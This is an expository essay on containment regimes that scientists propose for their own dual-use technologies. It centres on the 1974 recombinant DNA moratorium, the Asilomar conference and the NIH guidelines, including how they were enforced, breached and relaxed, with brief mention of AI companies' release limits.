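# Containment regimes for dual-use technologies proposed by the technologists developing them

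## What insider-led containment is and how to judge whether it held

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Several of the signers had helped to develop the technique and wanted to go on using it. In the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), they admitted that their worry rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. They asked for a moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to a named class of work. The National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, counts it as the first voluntary moratorium in the history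 of science.

Insider-led containment means limits on a technology that the people developing it propose, whether or not a government later enforces them. Scientists and engineers have proposed such limits since 1939, in fields from nuclear physics to artificial intelligence (AI). Some limits stop the work. Others let it continue in safer laboratories, keep results out of journals, attach conditions to grants or restrict the sale of a material that the work needs. People disagree about whether these limits work, partly because they define success differently.

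### Dual-use technology and containment

A dual-use technology is knowledge or equipment that serves beneficial purposes and can also cause serious harm, by accident or design. Legal definitions are often narrower. Dual-use items in European Union export law are those with both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. The technology discussed in the 1974 letter hardly fits that definition. The letter's signers feared that gut bacteria carrying new genes would spread, which could happen without any military use.

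Officials who oversee biology instead distinguish between good and harmful ends. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual use research as legitimate research whose results can be used for either. Because that covers a great deal of biology, the policy had a narrower category, research "of concern", for work that someone could misapply with little or no modification to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Experts had to see a non-trivial likelihood of this, so an outcome that was technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

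The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), reproduces the 2012 definition of such research, which covered only research that someone could "directly" misapply with "broad" consequences. The 2024 definition dropped both words. ASPR also records that the White House replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new policy's central category is dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous by giving it new or stronger properties.

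Definitions based on misuse leave out laboratory accidents, the risk the 1974 signers had in mind. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* covers accidents as well as inadvertent and deliberate misuse, and so does the broad definition of dual-use technology.

A broad definition of dual-use makes it hard to set workable limits, though. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called AI dual-use in both the military and the wider sense, and likened it to human intelligence, which people also use for good and bad ends. They doubted that researchers could simply avoid producing work with harmful applications. If they were right, a limit on everything dual-use would cover nearly all AI research. Workable proposals restrict only a specific part of the work, such as two types of experiment.

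Laboratory workers use "containment" for the sealed rooms, procedures and weakened organisms that keep a hazard from spreading. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses it far more broadly in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), to mean the ability to control a technology, and to shut it down if need be, at any stage of its development or use. No profession has that ability over its own field. A containment regime is something more modest, a set of limits on a named class of work together with whatever leads people to observe them, whether law, money or the opinion of colleagues.

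Containment includes both restraint and rules under which work on a technology continues. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses "restraint" for a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

### Who proposes the limits, and why

Some limits came from governments, and developers then accepted or fought them. Cryptography belongs partly to this group. From the late 1970s the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, wanted to see academic papers on the subject before publication, and federal rules required a licence to export strong encryption. Some academic cryptographers agreed to submit their papers voluntarily, while others fought the controls, eventually in court.

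Whether scientists act on their own or under government pressure affects what we can learn from a case. A researcher who withholds her own results shows what a profession can do by itself, while one who sends a paper to a government agency to avoid a worse law shows what a government can get by asking. In practice the two overlap, since officials sometimes take over rules that scientists wrote, and scientists sometimes write rules because they expect officials to step in.

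Developers have several reasons for proposing limits on themselves. The 1974 signers said they feared harm, and there is little cause to doubt them, but people in the same community also had other motives. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined the signers' letter and the conference that followed in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. The study is good evidence that a motive can operate, but it provides little evidence of how common that motive is because it covers a single episode.

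Fear of outside regulation was a prominent motive. Attendees and critics have said that many of the scientists wanted to keep control of their field. They thought rules they wrote themselves would be better informed than government regulation and easier to loosen later. Legal liability had a more sudden effect. On the last night of the conference, the law professor Roger Dworkin described what might happen to researchers and their institutions if recombinant DNA injured anyone. According to Grace, the talk scared its listeners and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day.

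Paul Berg, who chaired the committee behind the letter, thought that scientists won public trust by raising the danger themselves, and that they would have had much less if somebody else had raised it against them. Similarly, one guiding principle of the 2024 U.S. Government policy is that effective oversight helps keep public trust in the life sciences.

Advantage over rivals is harder to document because nobody announces it. A limit can burden newcomers more than established laboratories, which already have equipment, trained staff and perhaps earlier results. Grace reports that top scientists became much more concerned once less skilled ones could do recombinant DNA work. She suggests that the top scientists may have been too relaxed about their own experiments, or that less expert work may really have been less safe. A wish to keep competitors out would also be consistent with their concern,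 but Grace does not draw that conclusion and the study does not establish it.

None of these motives determines whether a regime works. A company that follows a safety rule only because it fears a lawsuit is still following the rule, and people who sincerely fear harm can still overlook risks in their own work. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, who were all involved in the events of 1974 and 1975, each remarked that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had first warned Berg about one of Berg's experiments, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

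Scientists who want to keep regulators out have a reason to restrain themselves, but also to look more in control than they are. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suspected the latter at Asilomar, where the organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length beside the main recommendations.

A regime also needs compliance from people who do not share its founders' motives. Berg's committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly to improve the chance that colleagues would accept it, so the list did not reflect the committee's fears alone.

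### Four outcomes

A rule can succeed in getting people to comply or in preventing harm. Grace treats these as intermediate and ultimate goals, and uses an example to show that achieving the first may do little for the second. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and elaborate precautions halve the chance. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they extend the expected wait from one month to only two, even if everyone follows them perfectly. If the hazard turns out not to exist, a rule cannot prevent harm however well people follow it.

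Averted harm is thus rarely observable, but it is usually possible to see what people did with a rule, and there is often a record of how dangerous they believed the work to be at the time. Those two things are enough to define four outcomes.

A regime *held* if its participants kept its terms for as long as the terms applied. A regime can therefore end without having failed. The 1974 signers asked for a delay until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolved some of the open questions, so a researcher who resumed work after that point did not break the terms. A proposal that nobody joined had no participants, so it cannot have held.

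A regime was *relaxed on evidence* if people loosened it because new findings had lowered the estimated danger. It *eroded* if they breached, narrowed or abandoned it although the estimated danger had not fallen. The two can look identical from outside, because in both a strict rule becomes looser. The order of events and the source of the new estimate help to tell them apart. If experiments lowered the estimate before anyone changed the rule, and people with no stake in the work accept those experiments, the loosening followed the evidence. If a laboratory drops a precaution a month after its rival does, with no new measurements in between, competition is the better explanation. Both labels are open to some doubt when the developers who want a looser rule also produce the findings that justify it.

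*Replaced by the state* applies where law, classification (official secrecy) or government funding rules took over a regime's function. The label doesn't imply success or failure. A government may take over a rule because it worked and ministers want it to last, or because too many people were ignoring it. More than one of these labels can apply to a regime over time, for instance if it held for some years before the state replaced it.

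### What to ask of each case

Judging whether a regime held requires knowing whom it bound. The 1974 signers addressed their letter to scientists everywhere, but it could bind only those who agreed with it. A funding agency can bind everyone who takes its money, but it has much less power over a company that doesn't.

Duration matters because restraint tends to become harder to maintain the longer it lasts, as the experiments that people have given up become easier and more valuable. A clear end point helps by giving impatient researchers a reason to wait. An open-ended promise has to last through changes of staff, funding and opinion that the people who made it could not foresee.

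Containment is easier to check when the work leaves traces, such as a published paper, an order for a rare material or a large building, but some work leaves almost none. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that others reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks, and that researchers often released their code along with their papers. Anyone trying to limit the spread of such a result would have had very little to inspect.

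Someone who breached a containment regime could lose a grant, a job or the respect of colleagues, or face a criminal charge. Losing colleagues' respect is a serious penalty in a field where everybody knows everybody. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspects voluntary consensus was easier to reach in the 1970s because the field was small, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today.

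How a regime ended most directly distinguishes the four outcomes, but participants' explanations need checking against the dates, because people who have given up on a rule have an interest in believing that the danger had passed. Historians can also misjudge the reason. Maas points out that when a state drops a promising weapon, later observers often assume it would never have worked, although the state may have dropped it because of risk, cost, a treaty or a quarrel between ministries.

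### The cases

Several of the cases below have more than one proposer because a government took up or extended what developers had begun. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes two examples, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA and a White House framework for screening DNA orders.

| Technology | Dates | What the limit covered | Who proposed it |
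|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 1939–1940 | Publication of results that could help to build a bomb | Leo Szilard and other physicists |
| Uranium | From 1946 | Ownership of uranium and of the plants that process it | Scientists and officials advising the US government |
| Recombinant DNA: halt | 1974–1975 | Two types of experiment | Paul Berg's committee of molecular biologists |
| Recombinant DNA: guidelines | From 1975 | Laboratory conditions, graded by estimated hazard | Scientists at Asilomar; then NIH, as a funder |
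| Cryptography | From 1977 | Publication of research; export of encryption | US government; some cryptographers accepted review of papers, others fought the controls |
| Made-to-order DNA | From 2009 | Sale of hazardous sequences | DNA synthesis companies; then the US government |
| Gain-of-function experiments | From 2012 | Work that could make a pathogen more dangerous; later, federal money for it | Influenza researchers; then the US government |
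| Edited human embryos | From 2015 | Pregnancies begun with edited embryos | Biologists, among them developers of gene editing |
| Mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) | From 2024 | Creation of mirror bacteria; from 2026, federal money for mirror organisms | Biologists, some of whom had worked towards it; then the US government |
| AI models | From 2019 | Release of models; from 2023, also development beyond stated levels of dangerous ability | AI companies |

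All of these cases left a public record, which makes them an unusual sample. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But his examples are mainly decisions by governments, and they show rather little about what scientists can achieve among themselves. With insiders, people may well overestimate how often restraint happens, because an appeal that no colleague answered is easy to forget. Grace makes a similar point about Asilomar: the actions that people still discuss are the ones that proved important, so it is not very surprising that most of them achieved their immediate aims.

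## Calling a temporary halt: recombinant DNA, 1973–1975

A halt is the bluntest limit researchers can place on their own work. They only have to agree on which experiments not to do and for how long, without needing a special laboratory or licensing office. Molecular biologists called for a halt in July 1974 because making recombinant DNA had gone from very difficult to fairly easy in about two years.

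### How the technique works

Genes seldom pass between unrelated species. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen explained to general readers that even bacteria living side by side mostly do not exchange genes. Plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome, are an exception because they copy themselves and sometimes move from one bacterium to another.

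To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two sources, one of them a carrier such as a plasmid or virus, with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts only at a particular sequence. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other ends cut in the same way, and a second enzyme seals the join. The researcher then puts the combined molecule into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. Biologists call this cloning because every bacterium in a colony carries the same piece of DNA. Cohen (2013), in *DNA cloning*, describes his group's 1973 experiments as following these steps, with a plasmid as the carrier.

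Joining DNA from two species originally took six enzymes. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, thought probably nobody else in the world had all six. In 1972 she found a way to do it with two. She recalled in *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Distillations podcast history, that a bright high-school student might then have managed it as a science project.

### One laboratory stops

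Mertz's own project was to use *E. coli* to copy genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where it alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes might spread among people. On 28 June he telephoned Berg to object.

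Berg was indignant at first, but he began asking colleagues what they thought. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former NIH director, describes his talks on the NIH campus with virologists who worked on SV40. Some evidence about the virus already existed because it had contaminated early polio vaccine. By January 1973 the records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, though everyone recognised that a fuller search was needed. Berg could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk. He was willing to accept the risk himself but doubted that he could make that choice for the people around him, and in autumn 1971 he postponed the experiment.

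Accounts of Mertz's part differ. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she was uneasy about genetic engineering and told Berg she would not continue with the original plan. In the podcast, she remembered being distressed that others had stopped a project she thought was really good. She may well have felt both. When she made new combinations of SV40 and plasmid DNA in 1972, she sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria.

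Berg's group lost ground by stopping alone. In early 1973, Cohen and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned DNA without using tumour viruses. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them to clone frog DNA. Berg learned of the experiment only after it had worked, and was upset that his group had lost its priority. A halt across the whole field removes most of the head start that rivals gain when one laboratory stops by itself.

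### From a vote to a committee

Boyer described the first cloning results in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The discussion took about half an hour on the last morning. The attendees who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine, and to publish the letter.

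In their draft, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that some hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In September, *Science* printed a milder version, in which the molecules "may prove hazardous". Singer and Söll asked in both versions for a committee to study the problem and recommend action if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop work.

At Singer's suggestion, the Academy turned to Berg, but his committee did not meet until 17 April 1974. By then researchers were asking Cohen and Berg for plasmids almost daily. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg was shocked that some of them were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. When he asked callers about the dangers, he found that they had not really considered them.

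Seven scientists attended the one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Norton Zinder reportedly told the others that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Four more scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, later signed the resulting letter, and the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences endorsed it. The committee released the letter at a press conference on 18 July.

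### What the letter asked for

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked scientists to defer two classes of experiment.

- **Type 1** covered new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production that they did not already have. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
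- **Type 2** covered joining any of the DNA of an animal virus, whether or not the virus caused cancer, to a self-copying element such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus. Mertz's abandoned experiment was of this type.

The letter only advised caution about joining other animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of bacterial viruses. Because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, it said scientists should weigh such plans carefully and not undertake them "lightly". This advice would have covered Morrow's frog experiment and any attempt to make insulin in bacteria from an animal or human gene, a prospect that *The New York Times* had described two months earlier. The halt therefore did not cover the application that most interested industry.

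The signers set no end date for the deferral and described the conditions for ending it in two slightly different ways, both open to argument. One passage asked for a delay until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods to stop the molecules spreading, so good containment could have ended the halt even if the hazards remained unknown. The closing passage asked only for attempts to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution" of the open questions. In practice, the deferral lasted until the international meeting that the letter had proposed for early 1975.

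The letter also asked the NIH director to consider setting up a committee to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines. The word "moratorium" does not appear in the letter. The historian Matthew Cobb told Distillations that the term came from debates over atomic weapons.

### Did everyone comply?

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium "was universally observed". They were well placed to hear of a breach, but they had also helped to organise the halt and the conference that followed, and they did not explain how anyone had established that everyone had complied. The National Library of Medicine also uses the words "universally observed", and Grace writes that scientists universally adhered to the halt. The similar wording suggests that the three statements are not independent.

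In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a US bioethics commission, Robert Cook-Deegan claimed only that no violations of the voluntary phase "are known to have occurred". One obvious suspect was Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who called the dangers "imaginary" and was later accused of breaking NIH's rules. Cook-Deegan concluded from the documents that Thomas had violated neither the rules nor the earlier halt.

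Nobody was assigned to check compliance with the letter. It created no register of experiments and no inspectors, and NIH's new advisory committee did not meet until the Asilomar conference was ending, in February 1975. Detecting violations depended on less formal signs. Cohen said that when requests for his plasmid began, it was the only one known to be usable for such work, so many researchers had to ask for it, and some described what they planned to do. Scientists also need to publish to get credit for a discovery, and a paper reporting a deferred experiment would have exposed its author.

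These checks would have been poor at catching an unannounced experiment. The halt lasted only about seven months, and someone could have done the work during that time and published it afterwards without giving dates. Even under the formal rules that came later, a breach could be slow to come to light. In early 1977, researchers at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They had apparently misunderstood the rules at first, and the public learned of the breach only when *Science* ran a story that September.

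As far as anyone knows, the halt held. Universal compliance is plausible, but no one could verify it.

In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic cloning methods, naming Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter, as inventors. The filing deadline was close because the first results had appeared a year before. The letter did not mention patents, so the application did not breach its terms, but a Stanford memorandum of February 1975 expressed concern about how scientists would see a university that sought a patent while advising others to "go slow". Yi reports that Berg feared publicity about the application would disrupt the coming discussion of safety.

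### Why compliance was likely

Cobb says Berg's group could ask everyone in the field to stop because "they knew everybody". The signers were also unusually influential. Grace quotes Krimsky's remark that the list of names resembled a "Who's Who in molecular biology". James Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and David Baltimore and Berg would receive theirs within six years.

Several signers ran laboratories that could have done the deferred experiments. By asking colleagues to "join with" them, they accepted the same delay and made competitors less likely to suspect them of trying to get ahead. The patent application might have weakened that assurance if more people had known about it.

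Journals and funders made the request harder to ignore. *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* all published the letter, although that alone does not show that journals would have refused papers on deferred experiments. NIH funded much of the American work and some laboratories in Europe, and it was the main sponsor of the 1975 conference. Researchers who hoped for another grant presumably saw little advantage in defying a committee that NIH was helping. Britain's Medical Research Council, which supported the country's leading laboratories, set up a working party to decide how to respond.

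Because a conference was already planned, researchers could expect the question to come up again within months, and they could use the technique on other DNA in the meantime. The halt also came early, while few laboratories had the materials and experience to do the work. Mertz's simplification would let many more laboratories do it, so if the halt had come later, Berg's committee would have had to persuade people its members did not know.

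### Objections to the halt

Scientists complied with the halt, but not all of them agreed with it. Berg and Singer recalled "widespread consternation" about the restrictions, the reasons for them and the way the committee had announced them. Some scientists objected to any limit on their academic freedom, while others wanted a complete ban.

Watson was the best-known convert to the opposition. At the April 1974 discussion he had favoured an international meeting, and he signed the letter, but Grace reports that he soon firmly changed his mind. He had already been impatient with precautions in 1971, when he pressed the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis to share some hybrid viruses with Cold Spring Harbor, which Watson directed. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazards and agree to safeguards first. Cohen and Boyer also criticised the process, so at least three of the eleven signers came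 to doubt what they had helped to start.

Some critics thought the precautions would lead to more deaths than they prevented. Francis Black of Yale had made this argument in January 1973, at a meeting on tumour viruses, before anyone proposed the halt. He said that safety measures would leave money for fewer grants and delay the control of cancer. Even if five or ten people died, he argued, that might be a small loss compared with the lives saved.

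His reasoning depends on the size of the worst accident. Five or ten deaths among laboratory workers could be worth accepting if the research saved thousands of people. Berg's committee was worried about organisms that might multiply and spread outside the laboratory, and nobody could set an upper limit on the deaths those might cause. If such an outcome was at all likely, a short delay to learn more would do little harm by comparison.

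The critics' case looks stronger in hindsight. Berg and Singer accepted in 1995 that the scientists who saw no risk had probably been right, since millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. Grace concludes that the halt slowed promising research and was unlikely to have helped the science in other ways. On that view, the halt delayed useful work without preventing any harm, although the signers could not have known this in 1974. The loss was probably modest, because the halt was short and left much of the field open. Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

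The promised conference opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, with about 150 scientists invited from the United States and 12 other countries. Baltimore told them that the organisers hoped for agreement on general guidelines by the last morning, and that if they could not reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to.

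## Matching containment to estimated hazard: Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 decided to let most of the halted work resume, under precautions that increased with the estimated hazard. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk".

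A graded scheme, unlike a halt, requires ranking both hazards and precautions, and in 1975 nobody had measured the hazards. The organisers admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them up or down with experience.

### From a halt to a scale

According to Yi, three working groups made preliminary assessments of the hazards. One covered plasmids, one covered animal viruses, and one covered the DNA of eukaryotes (organisms, such as animals and plants, whose cells have a nucleus). The final statement defined four levels of risk. Minimal-risk work required little more than the usual precautions of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. For low-risk work, scientists could not draw up liquids by mouth and had to use a safety cabinet for anything likely to produce an aerosol. Moderate-risk work also required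 gloves and a room at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air would leak in rather than out. High-risk work required a laboratory with airlocks, showers, and equipment to treat air and waste.

All of this is physical containment, meaning laboratory design and procedures that keep an agent from escaping. The organisers expected more from biological containment, the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants realised at the meeting that geneticists could build such bacteria and plasmids. Berg and colleagues thought these might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but wanted investigators to test the weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

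The scale allowed much of the work that the 1974 letter had stopped. Scientists could now join animal-virus DNA to a plasmid if they used a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. The scale also applied to work that the halt had not covered, such as cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals. This work, which included Morrow's cloning of frog DNA, now required low-risk containment and the safest bacteria available. Only three kinds of experiment remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

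Grace reports that the organisers had planned to avoid a vote because they did not expect a consensus. Participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. Cohen later said that people who disagreed "were afraid to say so". If he was right, there was less agreement than the vote suggested.

The statement was not binding. It recommended that scientists use it as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. According to Cook-Deegan, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the draft at its first meeting as interim rules for federally funded research.

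### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) described two separate scales. P levels measured physical containment, and EK levels measured biological containment for experiments in *E. coli* K12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
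| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Special procedures and equipment to limit accidental escape |
| P3 | Stricter measures, including safety cabinets and rooms at reduced air pressure |
| P4 | An isolated building or suite designed for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary K12 with existing plasmids or bacterial viruses |
| EK2 | Genetically weakened K12 or carriers; in laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA alive outside special conditions |
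| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals and other environments had also confirmed |

Every permitted experiment needed one level from each scale, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other.

Suppose a laboratory wanted a particular gene from a chicken. The easiest method was a "shotgun" experiment, in which researchers cut up all the bird's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and searched the colonies for the right one. Nobody would know what else the fragments contained, so NIH required P3 and EK2. If the researchers first purified the fragment they wanted to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, they could lower either containment level by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Alternatively, they could start with the shotgun experiment and continue at P2 and EK1 once they had isolated the right colony, studied it rigorously and found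 no harmful genes.

The requirements were stricter for DNA from animals more closely related to humans, because their genes and hidden viruses seemed more likely to harm people. A shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed and few laboratories met the P4 standard, so the guidelines in effect halted these experiments for most researchers, even though NIH permitted them. The same rule covered DNA from animal viruses, so most laboratories could not have done Mertz's abandoned SV40 experiment either, although it would have been legal.

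NIH prohibited six classes of experiment. Three resembled the Asilomar list: DNA from dangerous pathogens and some tumour viruses, genes for very potent toxins, and large cultures that make harmful products, although the RAC could grant exceptions for large cultures. The other three were making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species, spreading drug resistance that could undermine treatment, and deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA. NIH considered the possible damage from a containment failure too great, even though P4 and a weakened host might well have contained some of these organisms.

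NIH's rules were generally stricter than those recommended at Asilomar, as its Federal Register notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, acknowledges. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) concedes that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was hardly any experience to go on.

### Who enforced the rules, and against whom

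NIH's power to enforce the guidelines came from its funding. The guidelines applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of release (NIH, 1976). Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards of their work, describe the containment and certify that suitable facilities existed. The university's biohazard committee inspected the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicant's judgement of the risk. The RAC advised on disputes, and NIH's director had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system before it could be used.

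The scientist who ran each project had primary responsibility for its safety. This was practical because that scientist knew the work best, but it relied on the person most inclined to think the experiments safe.

By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the guidelines to their grantees. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), an interagency committee secured agreement to require compliance across federally funded research, although the guidelines never became law.

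Companies that used only their own money were free to ignore the rules. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told Grace that everyone in industry nevertheless obeyed every RAC recommendation. Grace concludes that companies complied more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. Baltimore was recalling events from decades earlier, and he could hardly have known what went on in every private laboratory. But the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals for large-scale production.

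### Breaches and their consequences

Cook-Deegan knew of two violations of the guidelines. The more revealing was the cloning of the rat insulin gene at UCSF in early 1977, because it took place during a race with Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and another group at the City of Hope hospital. The laboratories competed almost hour by hour, but the RAC met four times a year.

In mid-January the RAC provisionally approved pBR322, a plasmid that made cloning much easier, but NIH's director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a UCSF postdoctoral researcher who had arrived from Germany six months earlier, heard about the approval by telephone and began work, apparently unaware that certification was a separate step. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, used pBR322 to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

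Ullrich's laboratory learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified pBR322. Its researchers made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. On 19 March, after his department chair spoke to NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with pMB9, a less convenient plasmid that NIH certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced the success at a press conference in May and did not mention the breach.

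A federal trial court took a harsher view in December 1995, when it ruled in a patent dispute between the University of California and Eli Lilly. It found that the researchers had knowingly violated the guidelines after 4 February, and that data they had published as coming from pMB9 actually came from the pBR322 experiments. The university appealed, and the appeal was still pending when Cook-Deegan wrote.

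The breach probably endangered nobody. By May 1977, tests at the University of Washington had shown that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. But the researchers could not have relied on those results, because competition had led them to break the rule a few months before the evidence supported relaxing it.

Enforcement was weak at every stage. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee first heard of the incident as a rumour from a technician. The director of NIH's recombinant DNA office, which called itself "desperately understaffed", learned of it in September from a reporter for *Science*. The following month, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the California group had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. The Senate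 held hearings. NIH and the university investigated but took no further action.

NIH held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas of Harvard for five months while investigators sorted out missing paperwork, although he had broken no rule.

The second violation was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into the blood cells of two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He treated them in Israel and Italy while a UCLA committee was still reviewing his plans, and he had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. Cline resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications. Cook-Deegan considers his violation of the rules protecting human subjects much more serious than his breach of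 the DNA guidelines, so the penalty is a poor guide to what NIH would have done about a laboratory breach alone.

### How the rules loosened

NIH had promised to review the guidelines at least once a year, but it had no clear procedure for changing them. Walters thinks this gap was a bigger problem than the guidelines' initial strictness, because any proposal to revise the rules could look like an attempt to break them. An activist Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare and members of Congress who wanted a new regulator may also have slowed revision. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly.

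NIH enlarged the RAC in late 1978 to include more people from outside science, and its members revised the guidelines several times. The guidelines were relaxed rapidly in the early 1980s. According to Walters, by about 1982 the RAC had essentially completed the task the Asilomar organisers had foreseen for it, and local committees handled the little oversight that remained. He estimates that the conference and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most.

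In 1980 and 1981 some scientists, including some of the Asilomar organisers who had supported the RAC's creation, proposed abolishing it and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, preferred to relax the guidelines further and keep the committee. The RAC soon began reviewing human gene therapy, the use of recombinant DNA to treat patients, and by December 1996 it had considered 149 proposed trials.

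In 1996, NIH proposed terminating the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), whose reviews of gene therapy partly duplicated those of the Food and Drug Administration (*Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After scientific societies and others objected, NIH kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15. Berg told Grace in 2015 that gene therapy was the main field the RAC still oversaw.

### Evidence or pressure?

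Some of the evidence available when the regime was relaxed came from efforts to assess the hazard directly. Specialists in gut infections who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that inserting DNA could not turn *E. coli* K12 into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists later gave mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, and the bacteria did not infect them. Researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature more freely than people had assumed, which made the laboratory combinations look less novel. Meanwhile, laboratories made huge numbers of recombinant organisms, and Berg recalled that "nothing of any serious consequences happened".

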